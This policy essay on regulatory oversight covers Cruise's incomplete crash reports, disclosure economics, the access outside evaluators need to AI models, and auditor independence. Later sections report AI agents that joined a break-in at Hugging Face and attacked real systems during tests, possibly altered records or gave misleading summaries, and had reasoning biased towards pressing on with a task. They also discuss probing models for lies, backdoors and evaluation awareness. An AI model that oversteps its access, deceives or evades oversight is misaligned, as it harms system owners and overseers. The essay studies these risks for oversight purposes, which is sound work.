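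These studies are only partly independent. Four of the larger study's six authors had also written Waymo's 2023 crash study, which lists Waymo as their employer. IIHS's researchers list Waymo as the publisher. The insurance claims come from outsiders, but Waymo supplied the mileage data and its staff helped choose the comparison. If Swiss Re or another insurer gave a regulator the anonymised claims, the regulator's statisticians could repeat the analysis.

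Liability claims also measure how often Waymo is to blame more than how often people get hurt around its cars, which crash counts measure better. A driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo will usually have no valid claim against the company, and rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Records from outside the firm, and the missing miles

Police reports are the most independent record of a crash, because an officer writes them. Waymo requests them for crashes with an alleged serious injury or death, and uses the officer's assessment to decide whether each crash belongs in its most severe category. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown. A regulator could obtain these reports directly, and should publish the number of unknown cases alongside the result. Police reports still miss many minor crashes, because police never hear about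 them.

Federal crash reports are more complete but less independent, since the company writes them. NHTSA has required them since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which applies when the automation was running within 30 seconds of a crash. IIHS (2026) told the agency in April that the order was the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles. The agency can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent, which gives companies a reason to report accurately.

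NHTSA designed the order to find defects, and it is awkward for measuring safety. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies and their contractors had often reported the same crash. The rules also changed in June 2025, when NHTSA set minimum levels of property damage for reporting, so a later fall in reported crashes could reflect the new rules instead of safer driving. That September, Waymo (2025) had to explain how it had fitted the new reports into its results.

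The order does not require companies to report their mileage, which is its most serious gap. Crash counts mean little without mileage, because a company with twice as many crashes may have driven ten times as far. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes that police might have heard about, and Cruise, then its main rival, had 41. Without Cruise's mileage, Teoh and colleagues could not say which company crashed more often per mile. Regulators can therefore be unable to use yardstick competition even when there are two firms to compare.

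Waymo is the only one of these companies that publishes enough mileage data for this kind of study, and it does so voluntarily. IIHS wants NHTSA to require monthly figures from every company, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. Waymo supports better reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), but legislation has stalled in Congress.

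California's new rules go further. They require companies to report their total miles whether they are testing or already carrying the public. Companies must also send the state their crash reports in the federal format, even if NHTSA drops its own requirement.

The companies will still report their own mileage, but it is easier to check than most of what they report. The DMV could compare it with odometer readings and trip records from a sample of cars. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if it had overstated its miles more than fivefold, so small errors would hardly matter.

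## Finding out what evidence is missing

The Waymo calculations assumed that the company had reported its crashes completely. In October 2023 its rival Cruise sent federal officials a report of a serious crash that left out the worst part. The case is unusually well documented because Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's Public Utilities Commission.

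### The months before the crash

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) allowed Cruise to expand its driverless taxi service in San Francisco. Within days, according to the California State Assembly, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions. Hull (2023) reported that one also collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger.

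At the time, the DMV had no formal power milder than suspending or revoking a permit. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to KQED.

The DMV had little data of its own on stalled cars and knew of them only from social media and the news. That January, San Francisco's transport authority had described a series of 911 calls about stopped cars and warned that they probably covered a fraction of the total, since most came late at night, when few people were around to notice.

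### What Cruise knew

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, then drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, but she survived. Cruise later explained that the car had tried to pull over because it mistook the collision for a side impact.

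Cruise's staff learned within hours that the car had dragged the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, Matt Wood, told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car seemed to have moved with her underneath. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second recording from nine cameras that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees attended meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 where people discussed it. Cruise still kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped completely after hitting her, and showed them a video that ended at the impact.

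### What the regulators saw

Notes from Cruise's preparation for a 10:30 a.m. video call with NHTSA show that a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the full recording and wait for questions. But Wood's internet connection kept failing, and at one point Wood paused the video at the impact to take questions. Wood did not restart it, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

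Cruise sent NHTSA the recording at 1:40 p.m. and filed its written crash report an hour later. The form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise did not mention the dragging in that report or in its ten-day update. It added the dragging in an updated report on 3 November.

Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what the DMV saw at 11:30 a.m. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the whole recording, with interruptions. One employee agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Both sides accept that Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel also heard second-hand that someone from the meeting had said something like "we dodged a bullet".

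Cruise's employee did not mention the dragging in a phone call to the Public Utilities Commission. The employee claimed to have offered to show the recording, but the commission's analyst denied this in a sworn statement.

City officials did see the dragging that day, because their video call worked. When Wood played the recording at 3:30 p.m., a fire department official noticed that the car had moved again, and the group watched the recording up to half a dozen times. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency, which the DMV did not name. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician.

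On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a new six-camera version, without the low front views that captured the movement most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the original that day. The Public Utilities Commission received its copy on 19 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds.

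### Cruise's explanation

Cruise's staff said they had expected the video to "speak for itself". They were also preoccupied with correcting early news reports, which had blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. Some thought the federal form needed to describe only the collision. Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, and found it implausible that Cruise would send NHTSA the recording on the first day while trying to hide it from the DMV.

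The law firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and its report contains a lot that embarrasses Cruise. But Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and the firm interviewed no regulators. *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024) called the report inaccurate and incomplete, and urged the commission not to settle the case on Cruise's account alone. The commission declined to investigate independently and relied on the report, according to SFist (2024).

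Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (November 2024). Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, at least for the written report, although no court tested the charge.

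Luu, who writes about software engineering, thinks Cruise behaved normally for a technology company and was probably more open than most large ones. If that is right, regulators should expect similar omissions from other firms, including those that don't think they are hiding anything.

Cruise paid three penalties. The Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). It also paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* and $500,000 in the criminal case. Separately, it paid the injured woman $8 million.

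The suspension hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless service everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles and cut about a quarter of its staff. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a firm often can't gain by withholding evidence if everyone knows that the firm has it and can't fake it. Suppose a product's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the regulator assumes that a silent firm is average, at 0.5, every firm above 0.5 will publish its evidence. The silent firms then average 0.25, so every firm above 0.25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing.

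Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if the firm might have no evidence. An unsafe firm can then pass for one that never ran the test. Suppose a firm holds evidence with probability p, and hides it whenever its safety is below some level t. A silent firm either has no evidence, in which case its expected safety is 0.5, or is hiding a result between 0 and t, which averages t/2. At the cut-off, the firm does equally well by publishing or staying silent:

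t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

Solving for t gives:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a firm has evidence (p) | Firm hides results below (t) | Share of all firms hiding a result | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

A duty to test and keep records raises p, the probability that a firm has a result. As p rises, firms can hide only increasingly bad results. The number of firms hiding something doesn't fall at first, because more of them now have a result to hide. But silence becomes much more suspicious, and once nearly every firm must have a result, a regulator can reasonably treat a missing one as a failure.

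Gaps in a firm's records can prevent investigators from finding out what happened. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote-assistance staff had seen on the evening under investigation. A requirement to record the staff's screens would have settled the question.

At Cruise, p was close to 1 for the crash itself, since everyone knew that the car had cameras. The theory would predict disclosure, but it assumes that the regulator notices that something is missing. Cruise accurately described the first part of the crash, and officials had no reason to suspect that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. A regulator should therefore ask specific questions on a standard form, such as "Did the vehicle move after first contact?" Cruise could leave the dragging out of a narrative, but to hide it on the form, it would have had to leave the answer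 blank or write something false.

### Registering tests in advance

Dye's firm has one result, but a real developer has many and can publish only the best. A system that passes a test one time in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Leading medical journals began to tackle this problem in 2005 by refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

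A safety regulator could ignore any favourable result from a test that the firm had not registered before running it. The firm would register the software version, the number of runs and the pass mark, and would later have to add the result or explain why it abandoned the test. Firms could still rehearse a test privately and register it once they expected to pass. To make this harder, the regulator could require software that automatically logs every run in a file that staff cannot edit. This would also suit AI developers, who run too many tests to register each one by hand.

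Registering tests in advance wouldn't have revealed that a Cruise car dragged a person, because nobody planned the crash. But it might have shown whether Cruise had ever tested what its cars would do with someone trapped underneath.

### All results and raw logs

The nine-camera recording was ready at 2:14 a.m. on 3 October, more than nine hours before the DMV's meeting. If Cruise's system had sent it to regulators automatically, the DMV would not have had to wait until 13 October or depend on Wood's internet connection. A rule requiring this would need to specify every camera and a fixed period, or a firm could send a version like the six-camera one. The DMV's request was a good model because it covered the time from 60 seconds before the impact until the police told Cruise to disable the car.

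Cruise also did not file California's crash report form, because it understood the form to apply only to cars with testing permits, and the car that dragged the woman had a deployment permit. A reporting duty should cover every vehicle on the road, as California's newer rules do.

Raw data is not enough, because officials may not see all of it. Some Cruise employees recalled that DMV officials had looked away from the video in shock, and a small agency can't watch every recording. The firm should also describe in writing everything the system did, so that officials can check the description against the recording.

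### Random samples

Regulators usually examine the worst incidents, so a firm can be careless about the rest without much risk. After the October crash, Cruise reviewed its earlier federal crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes with no severe injuries. NHTSA credits Cruise's review with finding the omissions.

A random audit could have found such reports earlier. If one report in 20 is incomplete, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one incomplete report. The regulator should choose the sample after the firm has filed its reports and ask for the raw logs behind each report in it.

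The regulator should also sample events that the firm did not report. The car's sensors can produce a list of every hard stop and possible contact, and officials can check whether any should have been in a crash report. Sampling would not have exposed the dragging any sooner, because regulators were already looking at that crash.

### Matching against outside records

Outside sources did expose problems at Cruise. When NHTSA opened its investigation on 16 October, it listed four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which it knew about only from social media. A Cruise engineer had also pointed out on 3 October that anyone could compare video from before the impact with bystanders' footage of where the car stopped and work out that it had moved.

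A regulator should make this comparison routinely, using emergency calls, fire and police records, and insurance claims. Two lists can even give an estimate of how many events are missing from both:

estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) / events on both lists

Suppose a firm reports 80 stalled cars, the city records 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. The two lists contain 90 different cars, so about ten are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a car more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists will probably include a car that blocks a fire engine and miss one that stalls in an empty street, so the true total is likely to be higher.

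For Cruise, this method would have given the DMV a rough count of stalled cars before August 2023. After the crash, a call to the fire department on the afternoon of 3 October would have revealed the dragging. The method works less well for an unreleased AI model, because a failed internal test produces no police report or emergency call, and the only witnesses may be the developer's employees.

### Protecting whistleblowers

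Over 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV and could have told the regulators. One later told Quinn Emanuel that they had felt uncomfortable when a colleague said the company was lucky the DMV had not asked. The employee who had set up Cruise's federal reporting system, who was on holiday at the time, thought the report should have included the dragging.

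A confidential line to the DMV might have brought the facts out that day, though nobody can know whether anyone would have used it. It would have to be open to contractors too, because it was a contractor at the scene who photographed the trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. The law should also protect people who report an omission even if they are not sure it was deliberate.

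Paying whistleblowers can also help regulators find missing evidence. Under a 2015 federal law, NHTSA can pay whistleblowers in the car industry 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. A whistleblower whose tip led to Cruise's $1.5 million penalty could have received $150,000 to $450,000.

### Making omission cost more

A firm will be tempted to hide a bad result if reporting it costs more than the likely punishment for hiding it. Let L be what the firm loses by reporting honestly, and d the chance that an omission comes to light. If it does, the firm suffers the same loss and also pays a fine. To make honesty the cheaper choice, the fine must satisfy:

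fine > L × (1 − d) / d

If honest reporting costs a firm $10 million and half of all omissions are discovered, the fine must exceed $10 million to deter the firm from omitting evidence. If only one in ten is discovered, the fine must exceed $90 million. Cruise's three penalties totaled $2.1 million, which would deter a firm facing a $10 million loss only if it expected to be caught at least 83% of the time. The other measures make fines more effective because each raises the chance of detection.

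Regulators can impose far larger penalties. General Motors itself had earlier agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor for failing to disclose a deadly defect, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. That case was much more serious, but it shows how small Cruise's fines were. Cruise's main punishment was losing its permits, but the DMV suspended them for both the car's behaviour and the omission, so other firms could not tell how much of the punishment was for the omission.

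A clearer rule would fine a firm for leaving out a required fact, even if no one could prove intent. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) already takes this approach to misleading omissions. Without such a rule, a regulator would have to prove intent, which in Cruise's case would mean showing what people were thinking during a video call with a bad connection.

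A firm that reports a bad result may still have to take its product out of service, but the regulator shouldn't also fine it for the result. The regulator could also waive the fine for a firm that corrects an omission within a day or two. Cruise's engineers presented their full analysis of the dragging to senior staff shortly after noon on 3 October. Such a rule would have given the company a strong reason to call NHTSA and the DMV back that afternoon.

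## Deciding how much access an outside evaluator needs

A firm that reports everything it knows may still have missed something, so a regulator also needs outside evaluators to examine the system. How much access they need depends on what the regulator wants to find out. An evaluator can talk to a chatbot to learn whether it gives dangerous advice, but those conversations won't reliably show what the developer trained it on.

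### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) divides access into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its replies. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers how the developer trained and deployed the model. At the time, most audits of leading models had relied on black-box access.

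Black-box access can still be extensive. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, evaluators can test a version without safeguards to find out whether the model is capable of explaining it. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

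The next level of access lets the evaluator see the probability that a language model gives each possible next word before it picks one. Suppose the model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only replies needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, while one who sees the probabilities can read its probability directly after a single try. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this grey-box access and also includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training has suppressed.

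White-box access includes the activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes while producing an answer. Evaluators can search them for signs of deception or for a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

Training data and documents help an evaluator decide what to test. If the firm trained a model on a lot of virology, the evaluator should check what the model knows about dangerous viruses. Documents also show how the firm reached its conclusions. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted version, a draft of the company's internal review of the report, and sample data from earlier tests.

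Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. This may be too pessimistic for narrow questions, since METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system in three weeks.

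### Why developers refuse

Developers worry about trade secrets, privacy, and theft or copying of the model, and the risks vary with the level of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that people can use even a model's replies to train a rival or to extract text from the training data, which may include personal information. Output probabilities can reveal the size of a model's hidden layers. With activations and gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the output), a skilled evaluator might reconstruct some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone who obtained all the weights could run the model without the developer.

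Training records would show competitors how the firm selects its data, and details of its safeguards would help attackers get around them. An evaluator who works for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another. Evaluations take staff time, and a long one could delay a release.

These fears are reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. But the key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

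However, most of the risks justify controlling access rather than refusing it. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators request activations through a restricted interface, or have them work on site with accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" with such precautions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the evaluation team, or using AI to summarise it, although the evaluators would then have to trust the summary.

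A sole developer has a stronger case for secrecy than most firms, since a leak could create its first competitor. But its refusal to give an evaluator access also does more harm, because the regulator can't learn about the technology from anyone else's model.

### Measuring what access adds

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with little access can compensate with more data or computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the target model, the number of queries it could use, and its number of parameters (adjustable numbers), which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

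The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two categories, and gave them gaps of different sizes. With a reasonably large probe, increasing the number of queries to as many as 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Enlarging the probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, but seeing inside the classifier by only 1 to 3.

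Access to the model's internals added little because the gap between the groups depends only on the classifier's predictions, which anyone who can query it can collect. An auditor who compared 50 people from each group would estimate the gap with a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, the standard error would be at most 1 point.

The second task was to catch a cheating developer. When the auditor sent a query to one of 1,500 classifiers, the developer sometimes returned the classifier's response to a different input. The substitute led to the opposite prediction with similar confidence, so it looked plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how well they separated honest responses from substitutes, where 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation.

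Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained more information about the classifier's actual input. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even full access often gave inconclusive results.

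The developer in this experiment was also fairly careless, because it handed over the substitute's real activations. A more determined developer could fake those too. An evaluator who suspects substitution should therefore run the model directly instead of relying on the developer to pass on the model's responses.

In the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four large language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive when a user asked whether a statement was true. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Their average scores on the 0.5-to-1 scale were roughly as follows:

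| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035.

### Exchanging one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can do equally well with less of one and more of the other. In the lie-detection task, 30 times as many transcripts nearly made up for lacking access to hidden layers, scoring 0.90 against 0.92 with access. If a developer refused to reveal activations, a regulator could use such a result to negotiate for thousands more transcripts instead and lose little accuracy.

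But extra queries didn't help a probe that had access only to the predictions in the substitution task, because they gave no sign of which responses were false. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that some backdoors are very hard to find from replies alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. More data can make an estimate more precise only if the replies contain the relevant information.

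Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but a team that could only query the model failed.

The exchange rates themselves are less useful to a regulator. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers, and Goyal and colleagues trained them on artificial data. For each combination, their contour charts show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, so the charts probably overstate how well the probes perform. However, a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

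The probes also learned from examples that researchers had labelled as honest or false. A regulator examining a new model won't have such labels for every kind of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie missing from their training data, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model gave a different answer than it did under neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. Extra training data usually made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had fitted too closely to one kind of lie.

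An exchange rate is also harder to work out when only one firm has the capability. Researchers need every level of access to the firm's model to calculate it, and that access is what the regulator is trying to negotiate. The regulator could use open models instead, but the four in this study differed widely. With only the reply text, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21, respectively.

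### Six days at OpenAI

Goyal and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as an example of how little authority outside auditors have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the restrictions they list, but also shows that OpenAI relaxed some of them during the investigation.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at its offices. They planned to stay two days. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts over six days. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit,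 so a report based on only the planned two days would have been noticeably worse.

Six days were still too few for three people to read the transcripts, most of which were extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. This made up for some of the missing time, but the agents made mistakes that METR did not catch for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the break-in, and METR could not rule out that it had given misleading summaries.

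METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR could therefore describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but could not tell a regulator whether the behaviour would happen again.

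The agreement also covered only 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July, so METR could not rule out that the agents had later altered some of the records.

METR could not query the main model involved, an internal one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. These were sensible precautions after a break-in, but they prevented METR from testing whether the model would act differently in other circumstances.

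Rerunning a model from partway through an incident can overturn a conclusion about why it acted. Anthropic studied incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. From the models' written reasoning, it first concluded that they had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Activations gave weak additional evidence that its statements did not always match its internal state. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote. METR had access mainly to the agents' written reasoning and messages, so its account of their motives is less certain than its account of their actions. A regulator could avoid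 this problem by requiring the developer to keep a secure copy of any model involved in an incident for evaluators to run in isolation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, apart from the removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The redactions probably limited readers' ability to check METR's findings more than they limited the findings themselves.

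METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but it checked the records OpenAI supplied by choosing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each came from. From this, it estimated that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators could use the same method whenever a firm supplies two sets of records that ought to match.

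Anthropic later offered METR better terms for investigating its own incidents. METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, staff could share confidential information, and the work would last eight weeks, with an option to extend it. These terms are closer to what METR thinks a full investigation needs. The Decoder reported that such an investigation could take weeks or months. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications did not include a report on the incidents. But the arrangement had already helped. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts it had missed, which led it to discover a fourth incident.

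### Choosing the least access that will work

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard access packages. Black-box access suits minor updates, grey-box access suits large improvements, and white-box access suits models that are a step beyond any earlier model, or cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. By this standard, a sole developer with a new and dangerous capability should usually give white-box access, which outside evaluators have tried least.

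A regulator can probably justify its request more easily if it asks for the access that a particular question requires. It shouldn't assume that the model's replies will be enough just because they are easiest to get. Newer models often recognise that they are being tested, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness, so good behaviour alone is weaker evidence of how they will act in real use.

Full access does not guarantee an answer either. Anthropic had all its own training records and still could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The table therefore lists the least access that could plausibly answer each question and the main weakness that would remain.

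| The regulator's question | Least access needed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product on sale give harmful answers? | Replies from the public product | Finds problems only after release |
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Replies to many queries about both groups | Misses groups that nobody compares |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Replies from a version without safeguards, plus fine-tuning if users can modify the model | Evaluators may not find the best way to draw out an ability |
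| How often would it give a rare, dangerous answer? | Output probabilities | Covers only the answers that evaluators check |
| Is the firm passing on the model's real responses? | Permission to run the model directly or, failing that, its activations | The firm could fake activations that it supplies itself |
| Is the model lying? | Activations from a layer near the output, with labelled examples of lies | Unreliable for new kinds of lie |
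| Does the model have a backdoor or a hidden objective? | White-box access, with training data where possible | A failed search does not prove that there is none |
| Why did the model cause an incident? | Full transcripts, staff interviews and several weeks to rerun the model | Some records may be missing or altered |
| Did training cause the behaviour, and will the fix work? | Training data and records, earlier versions of the model, and possibly months of work | The cause may remain unclear |

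## Keeping the evaluator independent of the firm

Even an evaluator with full access may write a lenient report if it needs the firm's money or goodwill. How much pressure the firm can apply depends largely on who chooses the evaluator, who pays for the work, who can end it, and who controls what the evaluator publishes. Under a private contract, the firm usually controls the first three and has a strong say in the fourth.

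### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on these decisions took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. This was despite rules that let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports and barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

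In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half the plants, randomly assigned each an auditor, and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges that did not compete for this work then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter $700.

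Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just under it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's audits under each system. The new system seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than attracting more honest ones.

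Pollution from plants in the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. They did find some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped. They argue that the parts reinforce each other. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and even with re-checks, an auditor known for leniency would still win more business if assignment weren't random. The old system's three-year limit also suggests that rotation does little by itself, since the next auditor also wants plants to hire it.

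### What carries over to a sole developer

Random assignment is much less useful when there are few evaluators. In the first year, 18 audit firms worked in the new system, so a plant with one friendly auditor had very roughly a one-in-18 chance of being assigned that firm. If only two organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, random assignment gives the developer an even chance of getting the one it prefers.

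Re-checks carry over better to a single firm because they compare one evaluator with another. But a regulator would need to do more of them. At a 20% re-check rate, a Gujarat auditor who invented ten readings had about an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. An evaluator that writes a single report on a single developer would have an 80% chance of escaping re-checks at that rate, so the regulator should re-check part of every evaluation.

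Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder to adopt. A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test, but nobody can measure whether a catastrophe was unlikely. Paying evaluators to agree on such judgements would only encourage them to copy each other.

The Gujarat experiment also does not show whether a levy would work as well, because the central pool held money the researchers had raised, not fees from the plants. And the plants had reason to fear an accurate report, since the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. An outside evaluation of an AI model has no comparable legal effect in the United States.

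### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic chose its own evaluators in September and October 2026. Amodei had promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The consulting firm Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, mainly through the AI business Faculty, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had also begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

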